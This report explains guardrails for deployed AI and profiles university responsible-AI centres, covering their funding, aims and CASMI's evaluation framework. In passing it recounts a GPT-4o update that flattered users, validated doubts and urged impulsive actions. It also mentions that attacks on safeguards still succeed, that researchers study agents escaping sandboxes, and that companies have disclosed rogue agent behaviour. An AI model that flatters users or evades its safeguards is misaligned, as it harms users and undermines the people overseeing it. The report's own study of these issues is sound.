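# Guardrails for deployed AI systems: what university responsible-AI centres build and how they measure success

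## What is a guardrail, and what is a responsible-AI centre?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a guardrail is any measure meant to keep a deployed system's behaviour or use within set limits. A deployed system, such as a bank's chatbot or the word suggestions on a phone, is an AI model in use by real users, together with the software, interface, rules and people around it. The companies that run these systems build their own guardrails. Some universities have also opened responsible-AI centres, which study how these systems affect people and how to prevent harm.

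One such centre is Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). Its director, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, said in *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?*, an interview published by the university's engineering school, that the promise of AI is that people can scale themselves up and have a bigger and better effect on the world. CASMI, he said, is working on the guardrails that will let them do it "without compromising our well-being". But a guardrail limits a system, and it is far from obvious that better guardrails will protect wellbeing, which is a matter of how a person's life goes.

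### Two senses of the word

Engineers mostly use "guardrail" to mean a technical guardrail, which is something built into the model or its software, such as a filter or a limit on the tools the model may use. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) trained to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that inspect each action a model takes and can stop it.

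An organisational guardrail consists of rules, roles and procedures. Examples include impact assessments, audits, incident reporting and the ten national "guardrails" for safe and responsible AI use that Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* refers to.

The two kinds of guardrail overlap when a rule is built into the system. The *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024) notes that developers can configure technical guardrails from an organisation's policies, ethical standards and the law. For example, a clinic that forbids its chatbot to recommend doses can add a filter that catches them. Many rules can't be enforced by software, such as one that requires a manager to read complaints within a day. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues more broadly that some controls belong in the choice of model, the isolation of a network or the design of people's work,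 and that checks on a running system are one layer of governance among several.

Hammond's use of "guardrail" leans towards the organisational sense. He describes CASMI's work as finding out what harms occur, tracing where in a system they arose, and drawing up best practices for avoiding them. Much of this work falls outside content filtering.

### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a woman writes to a general-purpose chatbot that she has lost her job and cannot see the point of going on. Guardrails can affect what happens next at eight points. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published parts of its practice for handling such messages, and these provide real examples for several of the eight.

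Developers can add the earliest guardrails during training, before a user types anything. They can remove harmful material from the data a model learns from. They can also have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the ones those people liked, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. But people's approval is a poor measure of whether an answer helps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained this way sometimes pander to the user, a fault called sycophancy. Anthropic works with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, to learn where and how a model should respond in conversations about self-harm.

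The next guardrail is the "system prompt", a set of instructions that the operator (whoever runs the service) writes and the model receives before any conversation starts. Claude's system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. The stated goal is to respond with compassion and point the person towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in an evening, far less time than it takes to retrain a model.

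An input filter may then check her message, and it can block the message, flag it or send it to a more cautious mode of the same service. Simply blocking this message would be about the worst result, since she would get an error notice in reply to a plea for help. An output filter checks the model's draft answer before she sees it.

The operator can also limit any tools that let the chatbot search the web, remember earlier conversations or operate a computer. Before launching a feature that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. The safeguards it added included an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

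The interface is also a guardrail. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, found that Claude's interface showed crisis resources when testers signalled a crisis, including a way to call or text 988, the US crisis line, directly from the platform. This can help even if the model's wording is clumsy.

Human review usually comes later, if at all. Bengio and colleagues call it impractical for a person to approve every reply in chat services with millions of users, and add that reviewers tend to trust machines more than they should ("automation bias"). Operators instead have people review a portion of what the software flags.

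The last place for a guardrail is the operator's rules. These set out who may use the service (Claude's users must be 18 or over), what counts as misuse, and what staff do when a warning comes from elsewhere, such as a worried friend. Anthropic has internal procedures for such reports, which include judging how specific and imminent a risk of suicide is. Human review and the operator's rules are organisational guardrails, and those in the other six places are technical.

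Operators stack these measures so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth, but this gives no guarantee. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), such stacks offer mainly empirical assurance: the layers detect and reduce problems, and testers have to keep attacking them to learn whether they still work. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but report that deliberate attacks on safeguards still succeed at a relatively high, though falling, rate. They also find little evidence on how well safeguards work across the variety of real use, and wide differences in how much developers disclose.

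An AI agent can take actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, as well as answer questions. Checking its text covers only part of the danger, because its decisions unfold over a chain of tool calls and some harm is irreversible once an action has run. The natural place for a guardrail is therefore just before each action. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor there can enforce a ban on named actions without error if it sees every action and can stop it.

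### The centres and their neighbours

A responsible-AI centre is a university unit with its own mission and funding that studies how to prevent harm from AI. CASMI is a project of Northwestern's engineering school, sponsored by the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes. It holds workshops twice a year and funds research, beginning in spring 2022 with projects at six universities. Under its evaluation framework, researchers first establish where a system's data came from, how the developers applied the algorithms and how the design handles human users. They then use those facts to assess how the system affects the goals and values of the field that uses it. The centre at Adelaide University brings together the university and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in partnership with the government of South Australia. One of its research themes is AI that can recognise when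 it knows too little to answer safely.

The boundary is not sharp. Pattie Maes's Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab wants technology to help people lead healthy and flourishing lives, which is close to Hammond's aim. But the group designs and tests systems that support memory, learning and critical thinking, so preventing harm is only part of its work.

A company's safety team can help change the product it evaluates. When Anthropic's Safeguards team finds a harmful pattern in Claude's answers, it can work with the company's trainers to update the reward model (the component that scores answers during training) or have the system prompt of a deployed model adjusted. A university centre can't make these changes to a product it does not own, but it can publish its findings and hope that the operator acts. Unlike the company's team, its professors normally do not work for the firm whose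 product they are judging.

Government testing institutes work on advanced AI, which is far removed from Hammond's example of word completion on a phone. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the UK government, studies the risks of advanced AI to inform governments. Looking back on its first year, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it described building sets of tests for the most powerful models and concentrating on "the gravest of risks". Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, not to be confused with CASMI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. NIST's list of evaluations includes joint tests with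 the UK institute before a model's release and an April 2026 assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An independent non-profit such as Common Sense Media is outside the company, as a university is. To assess Claude, it opened test accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. It tested the website and the app, on free and paid accounts, with web search and memory switched on and off. The resulting assessment judges one named product, and a parent can use it right away. CASMI lists research papers, workshops and further projects as its outcomes, which reach parents slowly, if at all.

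### Harm, wellbeing and benchmarks

In this report, a system does harm when it causes or contributes to a setback to the interests of a person, a group or society. Hammond uses the same three levels. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Filters act on hazards, but a reader may be unharmed by a dangerous paragraph and considerably harmed by one that looks harmless.

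In Hammond's example, a phone suggests a reply, the user taps it, and it works, so she taps the next one too. None of the suggested words is offensive or false, so a content filter would have nothing to block. Over time, however, she makes fewer of her own decisions, and her messages come to resemble everybody else's. Hammond worried that this habit leads to narrower views of the world and makes it harder for people to reach common ground, though he did not call it a crisis. He offered the example as an illustration, without data on how many people are affected or how badly.

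He also left "well-being" undefined, and there is no settled vocabulary for it. The Centre for Future Generations lists brain health, mental health, mental wellbeing, mental integrity and cognitive liberty among the competing terms. A workable definition of wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, measured for example by mood, health, relationships and the ability to act on one's own choices. Word completion affects the last of these. A definition based only on feeling well would miss that effect, since the woman tapping suggestions may be perfectly content.

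A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For a filter, the cases might be a few thousand messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and the score would be the share that the filter sorts correctly. Benchmarks take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

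### When the score and the user part company

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Pre-release testing is an organisational guardrail, but it did not stop this update. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare reactions to two versions. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

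The update made the model flatter people. According to OpenAI's description, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reproduces, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company first changed the system prompt to limit the effect and then withdrew the update (Willison, 2025). OpenAI said that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but that is not a finding that it harmed anyone. The case is stronger evidence of a flaw in the tests, which measured whether people liked the answers over a short period, when the problem was how agreeable answers affect people over a longer one.

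A guardrail can make two kinds of error: a missed case, where it lets harmful content through, and a false alarm, where it blocks or flags something harmless. Amer and colleagues point out that either error is easy to avoid alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. They also prove that avoiding both is sometimes impossible. For a model that can produce any text, an error-free filter exists only if some algorithm can decide whether a given output breaks the rule. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for idealised rules about whether a statement is true or what a program will do when it runs. Under those rules, any filter that stops every forbidden output must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often this happens in practice, and a filter may still be accurate enough to be useful.

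They also argue, on ethical grounds that do not depend on the mathematics, that a stricter filter is not automatically safer, because it can block information someone needs to recognise a danger or find a remedy. Suppose a benchmark labels any answer about toxic household mixtures as harmful, and a father asks which cleaning products he must never use together. If the filter lets the answer through, the benchmark counts a failure but does not count any accident the answer prevents.

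## Which university centres do this work, and who pays for them?

Foundations, governments and technology companies pay for this work. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety-science non-profit, committed $7 million to start CASMI at Northwestern University, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Launches Research Hub for AI Safety, Equity*. The Lilly Endowment, a private foundation, gave the University of Notre Dame $50.8 million for its DELTA Network, Angelus News reported. In India, Google put $1 million into the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to India Today NE's *IIT Madras launches the Centre for Responsible AI with Google's funding*. The University of Adelaide lists public partners for the Responsible AI Research Centre (RAIR) in Adelaide but gives no sums.

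Funders can also provide computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers access to computing that it valued at $250 million over five years. Part of this will go to three university groups: Imperial College London, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR) and the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD).

The table compares these seven groups. A dash marks a detail that the source in the last column does not give.

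| Centre and host | Founded | Known funder and sum | Stated aim | Main product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASMI, Northwestern University | 2022 | UL, $7 million over three years | Build safety and equity into AI | Research projects at several universities | Northwestern Engineering |
| RAIR, Adelaide | — | Partners: CSIRO and the South Australian government; sum — | Put Australia at the forefront of research into safe and responsible AI | Fundamental research | University of Adelaide |
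| CeRAI, IIT Madras | 2023 | Google, $1 million | Ethical and responsible AI, with a focus on India | Papers, datasets, software toolkits, guidelines | India Today NE |
| DELTA Network, Notre Dame | 2025 | Lilly Endowment, $50.8 million | A shared, faith-based framework for judging uses of AI | Courses, resources for pastors, public events | Angelus News |
| BOLD, led by Oxford | — | NVIDIA, a share of the computing | AI that learns, adapts and works alongside people | Research | NVIDIA |
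| SOFAIR, led by University College London | — | NVIDIA, a share of the computing | New open-source designs for AI and easier ways to develop it | Research | NVIDIA |
| Imperial College London | — | NVIDIA, a share of the computing | Safety and assurance for AI that acts in the physical world | Research in safety engineering and robotics | NVIDIA |

The three British groups only loosely fit the definition of a responsible-AI centre, because they develop AI as well as studying how to make it safe. The computing that NVIDIA provides may also be a small part of their resources.

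### How CASMI got its money

Northwestern and UL began working together in 2020 to map how machine learning was affecting human health and safety and how it might in future. On 7 February 2022, Underwriters Laboratories (2022) announced a $1.8 billion commitment to safety research and a second non-profit for standards development and public advocacy. Eight days later, UL and Northwestern announced CASMI, with $7 million over three years, equal to about 0.4 per cent of the $1.8 billion.

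UL's Digital Safety Research Institute promised expertise as well as money, and agreed to lead the centre's research and operations jointly with Northwestern, the host university. A funder in that position can influence which questions researchers ask. UL belongs to an enterprise that develops safety standards, so it has some reason to want AI safety to become something laboratories can test. It has no chatbot of its own to protect from unfavourable findings.

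The plan was to fund a first set of projects and begin sharing results within a year, then expand in the second and third years and look for links with industry. Hammond said the goal was to "go beyond platitudes" and work out in practice what it means for these technologies to be safe.

CASMI held its launch event on 8 April 2022, according to Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting and Panel Discussion* (2022). By August it was funding work at New York University, MIT, the University of California, Santa Cruz, the University of Wisconsin and California Polytechnic State University. That month CASMI (2022) issued an open call for more proposals.

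The early projects mostly concerned AI in ordinary use. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* mentions research into the unreliability of algorithmic personality tests used in hiring, and a framework for better stress tests of self-driving vehicles. Another project compared road-safety data from rural and urban areas and found gaps. CASMI's researchers also created a "Human Impact Scorecard" to assess how an AI system affects people's wellbeing.

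After the open call, CASMI awarded a second round of grants in November 2022, to eight projects at seven universities. In 2023 it publicised the total, $2.2 million. Each project could receive up to $275,000 over two years. The total is exactly eight times that limit, so CASMI seems to have budgeted the maximum for each project. Researchers at Northwestern itself led three of the eight.

This round alone equalled nearly a third of UL's commitment, though the individual grants were modest. A grant of $275,000 can support a small team for two years, but it would hardly pay for a study that follows thousands of users long enough to see whether a product has changed their lives.

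### Is UL still paying?

The three-year commitment would have run out around February 2025. Neither UL nor Northwestern appears to have announced a renewal or a closure.

According to Cause IQ, a service that compiles the tax filings of American non-profits, UL gave Northwestern $967,500 for research in 2022 and $2,316,716 in 2023. A similar compilation, Kindora's *Underwriters Laboratories*, adds a newer grant of $2,623,627 and dates it to 2025. That grant probably belongs to 2024, within the original term, because Kindora also dates the $2,316,716 grant a year later than Cause IQ does.

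If that is right, the three grants total about $5.9 million and fall within the original term, so they look more like instalments of the promised $7 million than a renewal. But the filings describe the purpose only as "research", and UL pays for research on batteries and fire as well as on AI, so some of the money may have been for other work. UL also made grants directly to Purdue and MIT, where CASMI has funded people, so the payments to Northwestern may not include everything CASMI's network received.

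UL could afford to continue its funding. It held assets of about $1.07 billion in 2023. It spent $91.7 million that year against revenue of $15.4 million, so it was already drawing on its reserves to pay for research. Northwestern was the largest recipient in UL's latest round of grants, with about 30 per cent of the money.

Other signs suggest CASMI survived the end of the term, at least in name. The programme for MDS-Rely's *2025 Chicago Summer Forum*, a materials-science meeting held that May, listed Hammond as CASMI's director. At the end of June 2026, CASMI's home page still named UL Research Institutes, the current name of UL's research arm, as its sponsor. In July 2026, Northwestern Engineering's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence* still listed the centre among the school's industry partnerships. None of this is strong evidence, since universities often leave such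 pages up for years.

In July 2026, the newest items on CASMI's news page dated from December 2024, shortly before UL's commitment was due to end and about when the two-year grants would have finished. That timing suggests the centre may have closed. However, most of the entries from the page's last months are Hammond's short commentaries on the week's AI news, and none after May 2024 are about a funded project. The gap may mean only that Hammond, or whoever posted his commentaries, stopped.

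UL Research Institutes' own list of CASMI news includes nothing about a renewal either. But the list is incomplete, because it omits an award that UL reported in *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* (2024). CASMI was funding projects at about ten universities when it won that award, and it is unknown whether it has funded any new projects since. A tax filing that clearly covers 2025 would be better evidence than any of these web pages.

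### What the centres are trying to do

CASMI and its grantees mainly study harms that people may already be suffering. The best argument for starting there is that researchers can observe those people and find out whether a remedy helped. In the 2022 round, Stevie Chancellor, of the University of Minnesota, proposed to find out what makes a social platform's recommendations helpful or harmful to people with mental illness. Her team would then design a change around the participants' needs and evaluate it. Maia Jacobs, of Northwestern, planned to work with pregnant patients on a tool that predicts the next day's stress, explains its prediction and recommends an exercise.

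A third project was about dark patterns, interfaces that interfere with people's decisions. David Choffnes and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University planned to record how common these are in AI-enabled devices and software, and to ask users how they perceive them. Their concern is similar to Hammond's worry about word completion.

The other projects in the round are less directly related to wellbeing. Kenneth Holstein's group at Carnegie Mellon proposed to study how social workers use AI predictions about people when the underlying records are often poor proxies for what the social workers care about. Sharon Yixuan Li, at Wisconsin, wanted to know how unfairness and unreliability in a large general-purpose model carry over when a developer adapts it to a new task. Romila Pradhan, at Purdue, planned to look for ways to diagnose bias in data. Haoqi Zhang, at Northwestern, was building tools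 to help designers describe human situations to a machine, such as what makes a place suitable for a child to ride a bicycle. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger planned to have varied groups of people write scenarios about AI's possible effects. Work like this could prevent a good deal of harm, but it first produces methods or tools that others must use before they improve anyone's life.

Studying present harms has a drawback too, because the systems change before the grants end. Li's proposal gave Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 as examples, and companies had replaced both with far more capable models well before a two-year project could finish. Findings about people probably last longer than findings about a particular model. If a type of recommendation makes distressed users feel worse, it may well do so whichever model produced it.

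RAIR and CeRAI focus more on turning widely accepted principles, such as fairness, privacy and reliability, into something engineers can build. RAIR says values must be "hard-wired into the very design of AI from the beginning". It brings together the software-engineering group at CSIRO's Data61 and machine-learning researchers at the University of Adelaide's Australian Institute for Machine Learning, which makes sense if the problem is one of design.

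CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, has said that predictions in fields such as healthcare and banking should be explainable, and that models need performance guarantees suited to each use. His centre plans to develop ways of assessing risk in each sector and to publish datasets specific to India. These datasets could be among its most useful products, because a diagnostic system that works well for patients in Boston may do worse in Chennai, and a hospital there cannot easily check this without local records.

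This approach can only be as good as its principles. A phone's word completion could protect privacy, work reliably and come with a clear explanation of every suggestion, but the person using it to write messages would still make fewer of their own decisions.

Some university groups concentrate on the most capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its collection of AI-safety papers from 35 laboratories and from individual authors. The laboratories include university centres, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and developers of advanced models, such as Anthropic and DeepMind.

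Researchers do this work because a very capable agent can do serious damage in one go, and they want to act before that happens. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that scrutiny has grown since Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed instances of rogue or undesired behaviour by their agents. Jakob Foerster, BOLD's founding director, argues that treating safety as an afterthought is no longer appropriate. At Imperial, Alessandra Russo is concerned with robots and other systems that act in the physical world, where some mistakes are hard to undo. But a test that shows an agent will stay within its permitted limits does not show whether the people who rely on it every day are better off.

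DELTA, which stands for dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency, tries to change the people who use AI. Its director, Meghan Sullivan, said that it is "very, very interested in forming the souls of users", and that its direct focus is not on changing technology policy or building Catholic AI systems. It plans to support up to 50 college courses on AI ethics, help teachers decide how to run their classrooms and help churches think about AI. It will also have an outpost in Silicon Valley, where it hopes to engage the people who build the technology.

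There is a good argument for this, because software can refuse a request but can't settle whether a student ought to write her own essay or a lonely man ought to call his brother instead of opening an app. Someone who has thought about such decisions about how to live may be safer with a badly designed system than someone who hasn't would be with a good one. DELTA says its framework, though openly Christian, should be accessible to people of any faith.

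The objection to educating users is that it puts the burden on the person with the least control over the product. A user can't see how a company trained its model, and someone in a crisis is in no state to apply an ethical framework. Education of this kind therefore seems a useful addition to guardrails but a poor replacement for them. Even so, the largest cash grant in the table, from Lilly, went to the one group that works mainly on users, and it is about seven times what UL committed to CASMI.

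### What company money can do

Google became the first "platinum" member of CeRAI's consortium by contributing $1 million. That is a trivial amount for Google, but it would pay for between three and four projects the size of CASMI's. Sanjay Gupta, Google's head in India, said the company was committed to sharing the practices it had been developing since 2018.

CeRAI intends to give policymakers recommendations and guidelines for each sector, and Google's products are in use in many of those sectors, which creates a clear conflict of interest. That alone is not evidence of bias, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Google changed a finding or asked for a favourable one. CeRAI also works with organisations that have other interests, including the legal-policy group Vidhi and the hospital CMC Vellore, which may make it harder for any single member to dominate.

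NVIDIA's $250 million pledge comes to $50 million a year, while UL's commitment to CASMI averaged $2.3 million a year. The two are only loosely comparable, because NVIDIA is offering computing to researchers across Britain. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and NVIDIA has not published the shares for BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial. The $250 million is NVIDIA's own valuation, which the company has not explained.

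The offer appeals to universities because few departments can pay to test an AI agent properly, which may mean running it many thousands of times in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. NVIDIA says the programme will support secure sandboxes, reproducible research and benchmarks for assessing safety. Other groups can more easily catch mistakes in a test if they can repeat it on the same equipment.

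A gift can steer research without changing any result, by making some questions easier to study. The donated computing is reserved for work on the safety and security of agents, so researchers testing whether an agent can break out of its sandbox will have plenty of it. A study of whether months of conversation with a chatbot make people lonelier would probably not qualify, and would in any case need interviewers and time more than computing. Over five years, an ambitious doctoral student is likely to notice which topic has resources.

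NVIDIA also has commercial interests in the programme. Some of the research will use its Sentry reference design and OpenShell, its software meant to run agents securely. If a university team found that agents could easily escape from OpenShell, it would be reporting a flaw in its donor's product while depending on that donor for next year's computing. The team might publish anyway, and NVIDIA might welcome the finding, but the team would be under pressure even if no one at NVIDIA contacted it. Neither NVIDIA's release nor India Today NE's report on Google's gift describes any protection for researchers in that position, such as a guaranteed right to publish.

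NVIDIA's donation will also create business for firms in its own market, because it will pay for the computing through British companies in its network of cloud partners. It already has investments in that market. In September 2025 it planned to put £2 billion into British AI, including a £500 million stake in the data-centre company Nscale, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia To Invest £2 Billion In UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut*. If Nscale supplied some of the computing, part of the gift would go to a company that NVIDIA partly owns, but NVIDIA has yet to agree on the providers or the commercial terms.

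A chipmaker's interests differ from those of a company that sells a chatbot. NVIDIA gains when people trust agents enough to use them widely, so it has good reason to want serious failures found and fixed. It has much less reason to pay for research that might conclude people should use AI less. That gap is important for wellbeing, since using a system less may sometimes be the best remedy.

These cases show how company money could affect the centres, but not how much it does. A fair test would compare what company-funded and independently funded groups conclude about the same product, and also look at the questions each group chose not to ask.

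### Public money

Government funding removes the problem of a company paying for research on its own products, but governments have their own aims. RAIR's stated purpose is to place Australia at the "global forefront" of research into safe and responsible AI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed NVIDIA's pledge as help in building "a distinctly British AI future". These are partly ambitions for national industry and prestige, which are compatible with protecting people but could be achieved without it. Governments also use AI, and RAIR might one day have to evaluate a partner's system.

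Public money for AI at a university also doesn't necessarily pay for preventing harm. Austin Journal's *NSF renews $20M grant for UT Austin’s artificial intelligence institute* describes an award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic science. The institute, IFML, works on the mathematics behind image-generating models, better magnetic resonance imaging and biotechnology that might help in the search for drugs. Its new funding will go partly towards the difficulties of training large models. This research is meant to make AI more capable, though better scans may well improve people's health. A budget line for "AI research" would count it together with work like CASMI's. The renewal is worth nearly three times UL's original commitment to CASMI.

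## How do the centres decide what counts as harm?

RAIR in Adelaide and CeRAI in Madras start from accepted principles such as fairness and privacy, while CASMI starts from the people a system affects and the work it is meant to support. CASMI uses an evaluation framework to judge a single system and a five-step plan to learn about harm across many systems.

CASMI's researchers found most ethical guidelines for AI too general to guide a developer. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 96 sets issued since 2018 by governments, companies and other bodies. An opaque model, whose workings nobody can follow, may be acceptable for choosing adverts, but in banking its opacity could be reason enough to reject it. Close studies of a single product are too specific, because their lessons are hard to apply elsewhere. Jenkins and colleagues therefore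 work at a level in between, judging a system within the field where people use it, such as medicine, law or journalism.

### Facts before judgement

Under the framework, an evaluator first establishes how the system works, without yet judging it. The evaluator starts with the data, asking where they came from, whom they cover, and how the developers cleaned and merged them. For instance, a form that nudges people towards certain answers can skew what a system learns from it. The evaluator next examines the algorithms, including which features of the data the developers picked, how they tested the model, and how far anyone can see why it gives a particular answer. The evaluator then looks at how people use the system, asking what job it does for them, whether they have the skill to judge its output, and whether they are likely to trust it too much.

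At this stage the evaluator only describes the system, though some of these facts may sound like criticisms. Suppose a machine hands a decision to a person whenever it cannot decide. That may be sensible in a credit check but could be dangerous in a moving car. The evaluator records the handover and considers later whether it is a problem in that setting.

Jenkins and colleagues separate the two phases mainly because people agree far more about how to establish facts than about how to judge them. If two evaluators accept the same description of a system and still disagree, they can at least see that they disagree about what matters. The two phases also require different expertise. For example, an engineer can trace a data set to its source but has no special authority on the purpose of parole.

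Jenkins and colleagues accept that design decisions often reflect somebody's values, and claim only that describing a system and judging it are separate jobs. But a description can contain a hidden judgement. CASMI's *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022), a list of about 200 open questions that came out of the framework, gives an example. Developers often use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's health. Cost is a worse measure of health for people with poor insurance, who may be ill and still get little treatment. An evaluator who writes that such a system "predicts health" has already made a mistake, and a debate about the goals of medicine may not uncover it.

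### The goals and values of a field

After gathering the facts, the evaluator compares them with the goals and values of the field. A goal is an outcome people in the field hope to achieve, and a value is a quality they want to preserve while pursuing it. For example, a teacher's goal may be to interest her students in chemistry, but if she values honesty, she won't use made-up stories to do it.

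Goals in this sense are aspirations. The evaluator wants to know what surgery is supposed to contribute to society, even though a surgeon may work for money or fame. Jenkins and colleagues suggest asking practitioners why they chose the field, what they praise at award ceremonies and what outsiders expect of them. Professional codes of ethics also help.

In November 2020, 52 researchers and practitioners tried the method at an online workshop, in groups of five to eight. The journalism group settled on two goals, adding to the public's knowledge and checking those in power, and on the values of fairness and balance. Jenkins and colleagues use a similar account of journalism to explain why a recommendation algorithm can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. An algorithm that shows people what they want suits advertising, but it works against journalism when it chooses their news,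 because part of journalism's purpose is to tell people things they would rather not hear.

Their other main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk for black convicts and underestimate it for white ones. Other researchers dispute this analysis. Jenkins and colleagues expect that most people would still feel uneasy about a parole board using COMPAS even if its predictions were perfect. They argue that parole exists to rehabilitate prisoners and return them to society, and that a forecast of crime draws the board's attention away from those goals.

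This argument depends heavily on what parole is for. The workshop's law group listed discouraging crime and maintaining order among the goals of law, alongside equal justice for everyone. If protecting the public is one of parole's purposes, a perfect forecast would serve that purpose rather well. The framework is useful for locating this disagreement, but it can't resolve it. Jenkins and colleagues say their workshops were too short to reach a consensus on goals and values.

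One participant objected that "People have goals; domains do not have goals." The reply was that experienced practitioners can usually explain what their work is for, and that an answer most reasonable practitioners could accept is good enough. That is plausible for medicine but harder to apply to a business whose field is in dispute. Facebook, for instance, could say that it isn't in journalism and owes nothing to journalism's goals. Jenkins and colleagues answer that about half of Facebook's users regularly got news there in 2021, but they admit that the boundaries of a field need more thought.

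The participants' main worry was that a list of noble aspirations leaves out profit, which is largely why companies adopt machine learning. Jenkins and colleagues don't count profit as a goal, partly because it doesn't distinguish one field from another and partly because they want a counterweight to it. They allow that it could count as a value, to be weighed against the others.

Weighing competing values is still an unsolved problem. The medicine groups listed accuracy, affordability and speed among their values, and a hospital may well have to choose between a cheap tool that answers in seconds and an expensive one that is right more often. Jenkins and colleagues want evaluators to defend such choices in moral terms, but they have no procedure for making them.

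### Word completion, worked through

Hammond's example of word completion on a phone is a good test because no single suggestion does any harm. Hammond told Northwestern Engineering that the software has learned to finish sentences from a large amount of text and offers the most likely reply. An evaluator would want to know whose writing it learned from, since a system trained mostly on office emails might make everyone's messages sound like office emails. The choice of algorithm also matters, because one that always offers the most likely phrase will seldom suggest an unusual or personal one. The interaction makes it easier to accept a suggestion, which takes one tap, than to write something else.

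The evaluator should also check whether the software learns from the suggestions people accept. If it does, accepting a phrase makes it more likely to be suggested, and accepted, again. CASMI's roadmap includes a theme on such self-reinforcing cycles, which covers how to tell whether they are a problem.

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) provides some experimental evidence on the effect. The study compared image captions that people wrote with different kinds of suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. People also wrote faster with suggestions, although fast typists gained less. This supports the idea that suggestions change what people write as well as how quickly they write it. However, writing a caption is very different from writing to a friend, and the study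 does not show that people form a lasting habit or that their view of the world narrows.

Private texting is harder to judge, because it isn't clear which field it belongs to. Suppose a man texts his sister that he is running ten minutes late. If he wants to get the message across, a suggested phrase does that and saves him trouble. The next day her dog dies, and he taps the suggestion "So sorry for your loss". Now he presumably wants to comfort her, and she may value words that are his own. The software works the same way in both cases. The judgement differs because of what the two people want from the exchange, which no professional body has written down.

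The same software is much easier to evaluate in a courtroom. Lawyers at a later CASMI workshop worried that autocomplete could make judges' legal analysis shallower. A judge owes the parties a decision that she has reasoned through, and law has explicit values, such as due process, against which an evaluator can check the software. Jenkins and colleagues say that identifying goals is easiest in fields with mature professions. The framework is therefore weakest in private life, where the harm Hammond describes mostly occurs.

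### From one system to many

The five-step plan came out of a workshop that CASMI held in January 2023 for AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other industries. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond wrote it up that year in a white paper, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*. They start with the difficulty of defining "safe" for AI. An aircraft is safe if it arrives, leaves its passengers unhurt and does not damage the environment. An AI system might count as safe if it harms nobody, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaced, or even if it might do less harm in future. A self-driving car that killed fewer people than human drivers do would meet the third of these standards but not the first.

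The participants did not choose between these meanings. They proposed that researchers catalogue specific harms, which developers could then avoid and auditors could check for.

1. Identify the types of harm, by learning from safety specialists in older fields and by analysing past incidents.
2. Map which types of system tend to cause which types of harm.
3. Quantify each harm, so that the worst get attention first.
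4. Remedy the harms that existing systems cause.
5. Prevent the same harms in new systems.

Einarsson and colleagues call the last two steps largely speculative, because outsiders have almost no way to make a system's owner act. Workshop participants proposed audits, legislation and legal liability. The white paper also claims that prevention will be impossible until people have remedied the harms of existing systems. This seems too strong. A developer who learns that a rival's hiring software discriminates against women can check a new product for the same fault, even if the rival never fixes the original.

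For the first step, Einarsson and colleagues sort harms by victim:

| Who is harmed | Example | Usual cause | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
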